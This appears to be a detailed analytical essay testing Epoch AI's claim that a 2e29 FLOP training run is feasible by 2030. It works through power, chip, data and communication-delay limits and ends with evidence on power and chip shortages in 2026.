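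Epoch AI estimates how much compute an old model would need to generate the training data for a new model trained with ten times as much compute. If the old model has N parameters, the new one has √10 × N, or about 3.2N. Training the new model on one token takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N FLOP. The old model normally uses 2N FLOP to produce a token. Earlier research by Epoch AI suggested that a model can match the quality of one trained with ten times the compute if it works step by step, using ten times as much computation per answer. Producing a token would then take 20N FLOP, about the same as training on it, so generating the whole dataset would roughly double the total compute.

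A developer with 500 trillion tokens of text would need to generate only the missing 320 trillion, which would add about 40 percent to the compute needed. But this estimate leaves out rejected answers. If only one in ten passes the check, generation takes ten times as much compute. There is precedent for using far more compute on generation than on training. For AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, DeepMind used about 100 times more compute on simulated games than on training the network. Using more compute per answer also typically stops helping after a ten- to hundredfold increase.

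The required volume, 320 trillion tokens, is large but not out of reach. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 37 trillion a year. Producing the required volume at that rate would take almost nine years, but usage has probably grown since then.

A more serious concern is model collapse, in which models get worse, or stop improving, because they train on too much output from other models. A model tends to reproduce common patterns more reliably than rare ones. A successor trained only on its output sees the rare patterns less often and reproduces them even less. Over several generations, much of the variety in the original data could disappear. If a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* is right that large datasets help mainly by including more examples of rare things, this loss would remove the main benefit of more data.

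Model collapse depends on synthetic data replacing human data. A developer that adds synthetic text to the original web text keeps the rare examples, although they make up a smaller share of the total. Checks against something outside the model, such as a software test, also add information the model did not have. They can remove wrong answers but cannot restore kinds of answers the model never produces. Epoch AI sees promising signs that such methods can prevent collapse but considers the question open. It leaves synthetic data out of its ceiling.

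### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes answer checking further. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. People have to supply the tasks and a way to check the answers, but not the solutions. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 generated trillions of tokens of attempts during training from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems.

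Reinforcement learning can therefore use a lot of compute with very little human text. If developers spent half of a 2e29 FLOP run on it, the other half would need about 580 trillion tokens at the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, compared with 820 trillion if the whole run were spent on text. Epoch AI expects the web to hold at least that much text by 2030. Difficult tasks whose answers a program can check become scarce instead, and these are easier to find in mathematics and software than in most other work.

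The savings matter only if the extra compute makes the model more capable. *Slowdown After 2028* presents evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already has. In the experiments, researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. More training did not raise the number of attempts this took. The training seemed to make models more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally, while reducing the variety of approaches they tried.

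According to the essay, other researchers needed only 1,000 worked examples to get ordinary models to perform about as well as models trained by reinforcement learning. If so few examples are enough, the ordinary models probably already had the ability.

These results may not generalize. With hundreds of attempts, a model can sometimes reach the right answer by luck, which makes the original models look more capable than they are. The experiments also date from early 2025 and covered only 150 to 450 training steps. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning. According to the forum estimate mentioned earlier, they may have used as much compute on it as on the earlier stage for the leading models of late 2025. Epoch AI reports that reasoning models improve with more of this training. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned board games without any human examples,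 which shows that the method can in principle create new abilities, although games have exact rules and a clear winner.

The dispute matters most to the data premise in fields other than mathematics and programming. If reinforcement learning can create abilities in many fields, developers could use most of a 2e29 FLOP run productively with the text they already have. If it mainly brings out abilities the model already has, its benefits depend on how much the model learned beforehand, and a larger run would still need more text or a good substitute.

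## Communication delays, within one data center and between distant ones

Some steps in training have to wait for others to finish, so more power, chips and data do not speed up every part of it. If the waiting alone takes longer than nine months, the run is infeasible no matter how many chips the developer has.

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own parameters and passes the results to the next. In the forward pass, data moves from the first layer to the last, and in the backward pass it moves back again. No layer can start on a piece of data until the layer before it has finished. Batches also follow one another, because each batch needs the parameters as the previous one left them. A run therefore takes at least

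number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

Extra chips can divide the work within a layer or a batch, but they do not reduce the number of these steps. Larger batches do, because the same data is then split into fewer batches.

### How large a batch can usefully be

The training program uses each batch to estimate how it should change the parameters. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, and more examples improve it, but only up to a point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

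progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, an update makes half as much progress as it would with unlimited examples. A batch four times larger achieves 80 percent of that maximum, so each update uses four times as much compute for 1.6 times the progress.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because a better model's mistakes are subtler and take more examples to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer from this that the critical batch size grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. Falcon-180B, which has 180 billion parameters, trained on batches of about 4 million tokens. If that was near the critical size, a model with 41 trillion parameters, the size suited to a 2e29 FLOP training run, could use batches of about 25 million tokens. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed 60 million tokens, which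 is rumored to be the largest batch size used for GPT-4.

### The latency wall

Latency is the delay before a result arrives, however small the calculation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds (µs), or millionths of a second, for one matrix multiplication on an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100. According to Epoch AI, sharing the result among the chips of an eight-chip server takes another 9.2 µs, for a total of 13.7 µs. Each batch of data passes through a layer twice, with four multiplications in a row each time, so each layer delays the batch by 8 × 13.7, or about 110 µs, which Epoch AI rounds up to 120.

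Larger models usually have more layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained:

layers = 0.088 × parameters^0.27

The number of layers grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, but it is only a small fraction of that cube root. A model with 700 trillion parameters would have about 900 layers, while the cube root of 700 trillion is almost 89,000.

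Epoch AI finds that 700 trillion parameters is about the most a developer could train in nine months with batches of 60 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model needs 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. The waiting time is then

230 million × 900 × 120 µs ≈ 25 million seconds

That is about nine and a half months, or just under nine if the delay is 110 µs. Training such a model would take 6e31 FLOP, 300 times the target of 2e29.

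This figure includes only delays inside a server. A very large run has to split each multiplication among many servers, which adds to the delay. On Nvidia's standard InfiniBand network, results travel up and down a tree of servers, so the delay grows with the logarithm of their number. Epoch AI considers a cluster of 300 million H100s in which groups of 16 servers share results. The signal travels up four levels and back down, taking 5 µs per level each way. This adds up to 40 of the roughly 50 µs that each multiplication takes. The eight multiplications in each layer then take about 400 µs, and the largest possible nine-month run falls to 7e30 FLOP.

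Epoch AI estimates that communication delays limit training runs to between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP, after allowing for uncertainty and for batch sizes that grow with the model. The low end of that range is 15 times the target.

The next table shows how many days a run of 2e29 FLOP would spend waiting, for a model with 41 trillion parameters and about 420 layers. The cluster would need far fewer than 300 million chips, so the delay per layer should fall between the two columns.

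| Tokens per batch | Updates | Waiting at 120 µs per layer | Waiting at 400 µs per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 205 million | 120 days | 400 days |
| 25 million | 33 million | 19 days | 63 days |
| 60 million | 14 million | 8 days | 26 days |

These are the shortest possible times. To use all its chips well, a developer has to split each batch into small pieces so that many layers can work at once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that this makes the effect of the delays about three times as large. With batches of 25 million tokens or more, the target still fits into nine months. With batches of 4 million, it would fit only if delays stayed near the lower figure and the developer accepted poor use of the chips.

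Many developers train on more than 20 tokens per parameter, which also increases the total communication delay. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run of 2e29 FLOP would train a smaller model with fewer layers but use over three times as many batches, making the total delay about 2.3 times as long.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the latency wall at about 2e31 FLOP for a three-month run. They assume batches of only 4 million tokens, which lowers the wall, but also only 100 layers and a shorter delay per layer, which raise it. Their batch size and number of layers suit a model of Falcon's size better than one with 400 trillion parameters, the largest possible at their wall. But both grow with the model, and in the formula for the shortest run one largely offsets the other. At the growth rates above, the larger model would have about eight times as many layers and batches about 13 times as large.

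Better hardware may not move the latency wall very far. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think anything like present technology could cut latency about tenfold at most. The largest possible run grows with the inverse square of the delay, so that cut would still allow a run a hundred times larger.

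Developers could also connect servers directly to one another instead of through a tree, though this would make the wiring more complicated. Meta modified Nvidia's communication software to train Llama 3.1 and claims that this cut tens of microseconds from each exchange. Developers could also build models with fewer, wider layers. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of a trained model's middle layers with little loss of quality. We do not know whether a model that starts with fewer layers would learn as well.

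### When chips wait for data

Chips can start to lose time moving data long before a training run reaches the latency wall. The ceilings in the 2024 study do not account for this limit.

An H100 can move only 3.35 trillion bytes per second to and from its memory, so to run at its full 8-bit speed it must do about 600 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows each takes about 2d³ operations but moves only 3d² numbers, so the work per number grows with d. Below about 900 rows, an H100 spends more time moving data than doing arithmetic. Dividing a training run among more chips gives each chip a smaller piece of the work, and eventually the pieces are too small to keep the chips busy.

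Developers divide the work in several ways at once:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips a different part of the batch. The groups exchange results once per update.
- Pipeline parallelism gives them different layers, so the output of one group becomes the input of the next.
- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. It needs the most frequent communication, after every one or two multiplications.
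- Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips.

The Falcon-180B training run split the batch 64 ways, the layers eight ways and the matrices eight ways, across 4,096 chips. Combining these three ways of dividing the work creates less traffic between chips than taking any one of them to an extreme.

The methods can also interfere with each other. If a whole batch goes through eight groups of layers in one piece, seven groups are always idle. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces, sent one after another, reduces the idle time to 18 percent, but it also makes the matrices smaller. Newer schedules can fill the idle time with other work, but they still need about twice as many pieces as groups.

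Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches all the ways of dividing a run and picks the fastest. They call a run efficient if its chips reach at least 80 percent of the speed a single chip can sustain. On H100s in servers of eight, the largest efficient three-month run is about 2e28 FLOP for a dense model and 7e28 for a mixture of experts. The dense figure is a tenth of the 2e29 target.

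Much of the difference comes from the length of the run. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the efficient limit grows with the square of the duration. A run that lasts three times as long gets three times as much compute from each chip, and it can train a larger model, which can use three times as many chips efficiently. Extending the run from three months to nine would therefore raise the limit ninefold, to about 1.8e29 FLOP, almost exactly the target. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates could be off by a factor of 10 or even 100, and they assume that chips never fail, which makes the limit look somewhat higher than it would be in practice.

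The limit is also gradual, unlike the latency wall. Beyond it, adding chips still speeds up training, but each chip contributes less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Eight times as many chips would then do about four to five times as much work. A developer could go past the limit by buying more chips and power than the ideal calculation requires.

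### Faster links and larger batches

Chips in the same server exchange data much faster than chips in different servers. In 2024, most of Nvidia's servers held eight chips. Linking more chips at the faster speed should therefore raise the limit, and in the simulations it does.

| Hardware for a three-month run | Dense model (FLOP) | Mixture of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2e28 | 7e28 |
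| Same, with delays ten times shorter | 1e29 | 7e28 |
| All chips linked at the speed used inside a server | 4e29 | 7e29 |
| Faster links and shorter delays together | 5e31 | 1e32 |

Developers may not need the hardware in the third row, which does not exist. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also examined Nvidia's SuperPOD, a system sold in 2024 that gives servers connections 4.5 times as fast. Developers could then spread each model over about 20 times as many chips, enough to keep its parameters in the small, very fast memory inside the processors. In the simplified calculation, data movement is then no longer a practical limit, and latency limits efficient runs to about 3e30 FLOP. Nvidia has since made larger groups of linked chips standard. Its Blackwell racks link 72 chips at high speed, and Google links thousands of its TPUs in one system.

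However, network speed has to keep up with chip speed. According to the simplified formula, doubling network speed raises the limit sixteenfold, and doubling chip speed while network and memory stay the same lowers it by the same factor. The H100 has a slightly lower limit than the older A100 because a server of H100s computes about three times as fast, but its memory and network are only about twice as fast.

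The imbalance persisted in 2026. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by 30 researchers from universities and chip companies, calls data movement the dominant bottleneck and notes that moving data now takes more energy than computing with it. It proposes stacking memory and processors in dense layers to shorten the distance data travels. But this is a ten-year plan, and little of it is likely to help a training run that starts in 2030.

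Larger batches would help even more than better hardware, because they reduce the number of updates and give each chip more work, but how far they can grow is uncertain. In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek reported that the critical batch size grows with roughly the cube root of training compute, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume roughly the sixth root. DeepSeek's rule would raise the efficient limit from 2e28 to 3e33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data than the rule of 20 tokens per parameter prescribes.

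Zhang and colleagues published a more moderate result later that year, based on the number of training tokens D:

critical batch size = 17.75 × D^0.47

For 300 billion tokens, this formula gives a batch of about 4 million tokens, similar to what developers used for models trained on that much data. For the 820 trillion tokens of the target run, it gives 180 million, seven times the 25 million implied by cube-root growth. Epoch AI put the formula into the simulator and found that efficient three-month runs would be possible up to about 3e30 FLOP, well above the target.

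All of these measurements come from models far smaller than one with 41 trillion parameters, and small differences in the exponent have a large effect when extrapolated that far. But the 2e28 FLOP limit assumes short runs, servers of eight chips and slowly growing batches. A developer aiming for 2e29 FLOP in 2030 could relax all three assumptions, and the estimates suggest that relaxing any one would make the target achievable, or nearly so.

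### One run across distant sites

Developers who cannot get enough power at one campus may want to spread a training run over several, and Epoch AI expects this to become more common. The natural method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch, and the sites combine their results before updating the model. They exchange data once per batch instead of several times per layer, so they can tolerate much longer delays.

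Epoch AI considered a deliberately unfavorable case, an 11,000 km loop of optical fiber connecting all the major data center regions in the United States. Light travels through fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around. Each update requires two trips, one to add up the sites' results and one to distribute the total, which together take 110 milliseconds. In 300 days, the sites could complete about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, that is enough for 14 quadrillion tokens and a run of 6e31 FLOP, so distance alone is not a serious obstacle.

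The amount of data is a bigger one. At every update, each site has to send and receive an adjustment for every parameter. With 8-bit numbers and F bits per second between neighboring sites, an exchange takes

2 × parameters × 8 / F + 0.11 seconds

A high-end network switch in 2024 could carry 51.2 terabits (trillion bits) per second. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one exchange over such a switch would take about 5 seconds. At that rate, 5 million updates would fit in 300 days, just enough to train a model of this size in a run of 3e28 FLOP.

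A run of 2e29 FLOP would need more capacity. To finish in nine months with batches of 60 million tokens, it would have to complete each update in about 1.7 seconds. The sites would have to exchange adjustments for 41 trillion parameters in that time, which takes about 410 terabits per second, or eight of these switches. With batches of 25 million tokens, they would need about 1,100 terabits per second, or 21 switches. These figures leave no separate time for computing, so the sites would have to send some results while still calculating the rest. They would need faster links if sending and calculating did not overlap completely.

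Such connections appear achievable. Epoch AI cites the network between Google's data centers as a precedent for using 8 to 32 switches per connection. It also expects switches to become 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast each year, reaching 380 to 850 terabits per second by 2030. A single switch might then carry most or all of the traffic in the first case. Epoch AI estimates that developers could connect sites at 4 to 20 petabits per second.

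At these speeds, the formula allows a 300-day run of roughly 2e30 to 8e30 FLOP with 60-million-token batches. Epoch AI's range is wider, 3e29 to 2e31, presumably because it also varies run length and batch size. Even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is above the target.

The fiber would cost little compared with the chips. MAREA, a 6,000 km cable under the Atlantic, cost $165 million and carries 200 terabits per second. At the same price per kilometer and terabit, an 11,000 km loop for the target run would cost between $600 million and $1.7 billion, less than 1 percent of the hundreds of billions needed for chips. Cables on land may cost more or less, but only a far higher cost would affect the decision.

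Developers have trained large models across several data centers since at least Gemini 1.0 Ultra, though Google did not disclose how far apart its sites were. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to a new one in Atlanta through a dedicated fiber network, so that both could work on the same training run. The sites are roughly 1,100 km apart, a distance light in fiber covers in about 6 milliseconds.

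### Exchanging results less often

The sites can also use slower connections if they do not combine their results after every batch. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of updates. The sites then average their changes, apply the result to a shared model and continue from there. In the original experiments, eight copies communicated 500 times less often than in ordinary training, and the final model was about as good. A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues, which avoids peaks in traffic.

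If sites combined their results every 100 updates, a run of 2e29 FLOP with 60-million-token batches would need only about 4 terabits per second between them, less than a tenth of what a single 2024 switch can carry. But the sites' copies of the model become less alike between exchanges, and averaging them may produce a worse model the longer they train separately and the more copies there are.

There is little evidence of how well DiLoCo works at large scale. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect and its partners used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using chips on three continents. That took about 6e22 FLOP, three million times less than the target. A developer with fast fiber would not need DiLoCo, but could fall back on it if connections turn out slower than planned.

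DiLoCo does not reduce delays inside a site, where chips must exchange results within every layer. The latency wall and the data-movement limit still apply to each copy of the model.

### Waiting for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a different kind of delay because the model has to write its answer to a task one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through all the layers. The model cannot learn from the attempt until the answer is finished and scored. When it trains on existing text, by contrast, it can process all the tokens in a passage at once.

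The latency figures above give a rough estimate of how long this takes. Suppose a developer spends half of a 2e29 FLOP run on reinforcement learning. A model trained with the other half would have about 29 trillion parameters and 380 layers. Writing a token needs only the forward pass, which takes about 55 µs per layer, so each token takes at least 21 milliseconds. An attempt of 100,000 tokens would last 35 minutes, or about two hours if the delays between servers also apply. Techniques that let a model guess several tokens at once can shorten this, but many tasks also require waiting for something outside the model, such as a long software test.

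If each round of attempts had to finish before the next began, four and a half months would allow about 5,600 rounds of 35 minutes each, compared with almost 10 million updates for training on text with the other half of the compute. To use 1e29 FLOP in so few rounds, the developer would have to run about 770,000 attempts in each. Each round would then contain 77 billion tokens, more than a thousand times the 60-million-token batch assumed for text. If an attempt took a full day, only 135 rounds would fit, with 32 million attempts in each.

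The developer could split each round into many smaller updates, but the later updates would then use attempts by an outdated version of the model. Starting new attempts before the old ones are finished keeps the chips busy but creates the same problem. Training on attempts from a slightly outdated model often works well enough, but the more outdated the model, the less useful its successes and failures are for improving the current one. Long tasks make this worse, because the model may go through many updates between the start of an attempt and its score.

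Reinforcement learning suits distant sites because most of the computation goes into separate attempts that do not need to exchange data. Each site only needs a recent copy of the model and sends back the text of its attempts with their scores. Sending all 29 trillion parameters over one 2024 switch would take about 5 seconds, which is negligible compared with attempts that last half an hour or more.

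## How the four limits combine and which binds first

A training run of 2e29 FLOP must stay within all four limits. The table shows the 80 percent range for each limit from Epoch AI's 2024 study, and the geometric midpoint of that range.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | Middle of the range | Chance of allowing 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2e29 | 50% |
| Chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 7e29 | 80% |
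| Data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3.5e30 | 82% |
| Communication delays | 3e30 to 1e32 | 1.7e31 | over 99% |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the ranges, not estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's median for chips is 9e29 FLOP, slightly above the middle. Its central estimate for power, 8 GW, would allow nearly 3e29 FLOP.

### How Epoch AI combines the limits

Epoch AI calculates the ceilings by simulation. For each uncertain input, such as the growth of power capacity or the length of a training run, it makes a low, a central and a high guess. The true value should have a 10 percent chance of being below the low guess and the same chance of being above the high one. The simulation draws a value for every input and calculates the four ceilings. The lowest ceiling is the largest feasible run in that draw. Repeating the draw many times produces a range of results.

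Calculating the power ceiling takes an extra step. For each draw, the program takes the smaller of the largest run the national power supply would allow and the largest run the fiber between sites would allow. If one large campus could support a larger run than that, the program uses the campus's limit instead.

Epoch AI makes some of the program's inputs rise and fall together, because drawing each one separately would often produce futures in which chip output doubles every year while hardly anyone builds data centers. It gives growth in American data center power and growth in chip production a rank correlation of 0.5, reasoning that investors who spend heavily on chips will probably spend heavily on power too. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two are unrelated, and 1 would mean that a higher draw for one always comes with a higher draw for the other. The stocks of text, images and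 video have correlations of 0.7 with one another. Run length has a correlation of −0.7 with improvements in chip performance, because developers have less reason to keep runs short when new chips are only slightly better.

The correlations between training length and growth in power and in chips appear to have the wrong sign. Epoch AI argues that developers will train for longer if power or chips are scarce, which implies a negative correlation, but the published value is +0.5 in both cases. With a negative value, long runs would partly make up for slow growth, and the ranges for power and chips would be narrower. The chance that power allows the target would stay near one half, because the target is in the middle of the power range. The chance that chips allow it would rise above 80 percent.

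### From the ranges to "likely"

Epoch AI calls a run of 2e29 FLOP "likely" feasible, and in one sentence "very likely". We can check this against the ranges by treating each one as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Since 80 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the middle, the standard deviation is the width of the range divided by 2.56.

For chips, the range runs from 10^29 to 10^30.7. It is 1.7 powers of ten wide, which gives a standard deviation of 0.66. The target is 0.55 powers of ten below the middle, or 0.83 standard deviations, and about 80 percent of a bell curve lies above that point. The same calculation gives the other chances in the table. If the four ceilings are independent, the chance that all of them allow the target is

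0.50 × 0.80 × 0.82 × 1.00 ≈ 0.33

One in three is well short of "likely", but the ceilings are not independent. Growth rates are correlated, and power and chips both depend on how long the run lasts and how large a share of the world's capacity one developer controls. Two ceilings that tend to be high together are both high enough more often than two independent ones would be. The next table shows how much this and other changes matter.

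| Assumption | Chance that all four allow 2e29 |
|---|---|
| Independent ceilings | 33% |
| Power and chip ceilings correlated at 0.5 | 37% |
| Power and chip ceilings perfectly correlated | 41% |
| All four perfectly correlated | 50% |
| Independent, with the power range centered on 3e29 | 38% |
| Independent, with three times as much power | 47% |
| Three times as much power, no data limit, power and chips correlated at 0.5 | 63% |

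Correlation alone can't raise the chance above 50 percent, because that is the chance that there will be enough power. Epoch AI's cautious inputs are a stronger reply. It did not count power plants beyond those in existing forecasts, or data generated by models. It considered only American power, although by its count Chinese companies installed more than a terawatt (1,000 GW) of generating capacity in ten years. It also assumed that developers would not train with 4-bit numbers, which researchers have tried on a small scale. If switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doubled the computation from each chip and each watt, the power and chip ceilings would both double, and the chance would rise from 33 to 48 percent.

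These omissions can justify "likely" only if several of them turn out well. Tripling the study's forecast of 30 GW for AI would take about 60 GW more, or 15 GW a year from the end of 2026. The United States added gas-fired capacity faster than that between 2000 and 2010. But even with that much power, the chance is below one half unless the data limit also disappears.

If training compute falls short of the 2e29 FLOP target in 2030, it may not fall short by much. If the four ceilings are independent, the lowest has a median of about 1e29 FLOP, half the target, which is a gap of six months at fourfold annual growth. There is also a 90 percent chance that all four ceilings allow at least 1.3e28 FLOP, about 25 times the compute of Grok 4. The ranges therefore strongly support continued growth, but give much weaker support to the exact figure of 2e29 FLOP by 2030.

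### Relaxing one limit can tighten another

Developers can often replace a scarce input with one they have more of, which the calculation so far does not account for. Doing so usually brings them closer to another limit.

Splitting a run among several sites reduces the power it needs at each one, but the sites then need fast connections, and the smaller the sites, the more connections the run needs. A 6 GW run would need 120 sites of 50 MW, the size at which New York's rules for large data centers begin. In the ring arrangement that Epoch AI considers, the traffic on each link hardly depends on the number of sites, so each of the 120 links would have to carry about 410 terabits per second. Six sites of 1 GW would need only six such links.

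Replacing human text with synthetic data takes extra compute. If a developer had to generate all of its data, total compute would double to 4e29 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute needed. The chance of having enough power for this is about 35 percent, down from 50, and the chance of having enough chips is 65 percent, down from 80. A developer would do better to use synthetic data only where human data runs short. If this fills the gap with 40 percent more compute, as in the earlier example with 500 trillion tokens of text, the chance of meeting all four limits rises only from 33 to 38 percent, because power and chips still limit training.

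The extra compute may be easier to find than these figures imply. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that developers can spread data generation over many sites more easily than training. They can also start generating data months before the training run, when the chips for that run are not yet in place.

Longer runs need less power and fewer chips for the same compute, but the model comes out later or is more dated when it does. By the earlier formula for the best run length, extending a run from six months to 8.6 months adds 43 percent to its compute but only about 6 percent to the useful training. A developer could reach 2e29 FLOP this way, but the last few months would add little to the model. The chips would also be unavailable for experiments and for users during that time.

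Developers can also ease a power shortage by replacing old chips with more efficient ones in data centers that already have electricity. BloombergNEF recommends doing this while waiting for new sites, according to 卜's *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*, a Chinese summary of a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant. With chips as efficient as those planned for Hyperion, the electricity that Colossus 1 used for its H100s could support about three times the computing power. But the owner has to buy the new chips and write off the old ones early.

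Communication delays are the least restrictive of the four limits. Developers can relax this limit further by using larger batches, which need little extra compute up to the critical batch size but much more beyond it.

Spending more can relax some limits faster than others. An AI company can outbid a phone maker for wafers, but Epoch AI notes that it can't as easily outbid other users for electricity, because American regulators oversee what utilities charge. Building new chip factories takes longer than most other ways of relaxing the limits. The consultancy RSM reports that most of the factories subsidized by the CHIPS Act, a 2022 American law, will not be fully operational until 2028 or 2029. A 2030 training run can use only chips sold by about the end of 2029, so those factories would contribute little more than a year of full production.

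| Limit | What relaxes it | How soon | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | New gas or solar plants | Two to five years | A fraction of the price of the chips; needs permits and, for gas, pipelines |
| Power at one site | Splitting the run | When the sites and fiber exist | Fiber for less than 1% of the price of the chips |
| Power | New chips in old data centers | Months, if chips are available | More chips and early write-offs |
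| Power and chips | A longer run | At once | A later or more dated model |
| Chips | Outbidding other buyers, converting memory lines | Months to a year or two | Higher prices for phones, computers and cars |
| Chips | New factories | Several years | Large investments that demand may not repay |
| Data | More passes, images and video | At once | Less learning per token |
| Data | Synthetic data | Now for mathematics and code, uncertain elsewhere | 40 to 100% more compute, or more if many answers fail the checks |
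| Delays | Larger batches | At once | Little up to the critical size, then much more compute |
| Delays | Faster links between chips | With new generations of hardware | More complex wiring |

### Power or chips in late 2026

In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to bind first, followed by chips. The bell curves give the same order. If the ceilings are independent, power is the lowest in about 59 percent of cases, chips in 23 percent and data in 17 percent. Epoch AI still considered power easier to expand than chip production, because many companies can build power plants but only a few can make the main parts of an AI chip. It also saw precedent for adding 100 GW of power if suppliers plan three to five years ahead.

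Events since then offer evidence for both limits. *Capital alone no longer clears a site* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley projects American data centers will be 38 GW short of power between 2026 and 2028. The bank expects the gap by 2028 to equal about a third of the power needed for the chips it expects companies to sell. Its analysts conclude that factories are already making more chips than there are places to put them.

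Some data centers are waiting for electricity. Fortune (2025) reports that Digital Realty applied in 2019 to build one in Santa Clara, California, and that six years later it was still an empty shell without full power. A 48 MW building nearby was also vacant. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has described chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," according to the newsletter Benzinga.

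Local opposition adds to the delays, and Morgan Stanley expects it to increase more than proportionally with the size of a project, which matters because a training run needs the largest sites. An example is Project Jupiter in New Mexico, one of the three large sites OpenAI is due to use by 2028. The Week's *Data centers* reports that state regulators blocked a gas pipeline for it and that Oracle, which is leasing the site, issued a notice to protect itself financially if the project is delayed or cancelled. Oracle has told investors that the lease is proceeding normally. Without Jupiter, OpenAI's large sites would have 3.1 GW of IT power in 2028 instead of 4.8 GW. In 216 days, the two remaining sites could complete at most about 1e29 FLOP, half the target, even with the efficient chips planned for Hyperion.

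But Morgan Stanley calculates the 38 GW shortfall before counting quick remedies such as gas turbines, fuel cells, sites next to nuclear plants and converted Bitcoin mines. Developers are already using some of these, so the actual gap will be smaller. Requests for grid connections exaggerate demand even more. Texas has more than 474 GW of requests, about 90 percent of them for data centers. That is over four times the roughly 100 GW that forecasters expect all the world's AI data centers to have in 2030. Many such requests are speculative or duplicates, as McKinsey's *Powering AI* observes, because a developer can apply in several places for a single data center.

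The main evidence that chips are the limit is the memory shortage, which was expected to last through 2027. Another argument is a calculation by the consultancy London Economics that expected American demand for data centers would take 90 percent of the world's chip supply through 2030, according to Energy Central's *There aren't enough AI chips to support data center projections, report says*. The consultancy considers this unrealistic and concludes that forecasts of electricity demand are too high. The United States now has between half and three quarters of the world's AI capacity, and taking 90 percent of the chips would leave very little for other countries.

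London Economics and Morgan Stanley measure shortages against different plans. Morgan Stanley finds too little power for expected chip sales, while London Economics finds too few chips to fill expected data centers. Both findings can be right if companies plan for more chips and power than suppliers can deliver.

Power and chips can also be scarce at the same time, because they can run short in different places. Suppose one company has 50,000 chips in Virginia and is waiting for a grid connection, while another has a powered building in Texas and is waiting for chips. Together they have what one working data center needs, but contracts, competition and the time it takes to fit out a building for particular chips make it hard for them to trade. Timing causes similar mismatches, since a company has to choose a site years before it opens but buys the servers only months before.

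Rents for AI chips are rising, and according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. A shortage of either chips or power would raise rents, because a customer who rents a chip also rents its place in a powered building. The price of memory is better evidence of a chip shortage, and buildings that stand empty for lack of electricity are better evidence of a power shortage.

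Idle equipment would also be evidence of a power shortage if there were more of it than normal delays explain. AI companies reportedly have almost $350 billion of assets not yet in use. Lichtenberg cites a Moody's forecast that the six largest builders of data centers will spend about $785 billion in 2026, and at that rate $350 billion is a little over five months of spending. The two figures may not cover the same companies, and the assets include unfinished buildings as well as chips, but a fast-growing industry would have a lot of equipment not yet in service even if nothing went wrong.

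The chip count gives a similar result. At the end of 2025, between 4 and 8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were not yet running, equal to about four to seven months of sales at that year's pace. Installation normally takes three to six months, so a lack of powered sites may explain some of the idle chips but need not explain most of them.

A serious shortage of sites might not leave many chips idle, because large cloud companies would order fewer rather than store chips that lose value. The shortage would then reduce Nvidia's sales. Those sales are still growing, but the company now warns investors that a lack of land, power, buildings or capital could hurt its results. It has also guaranteed $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments to help SB Energy, a SoftBank company, build data centers. A chip maker has little reason to take on such a risk unless it expects a shortage of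 sites to limit its sales.

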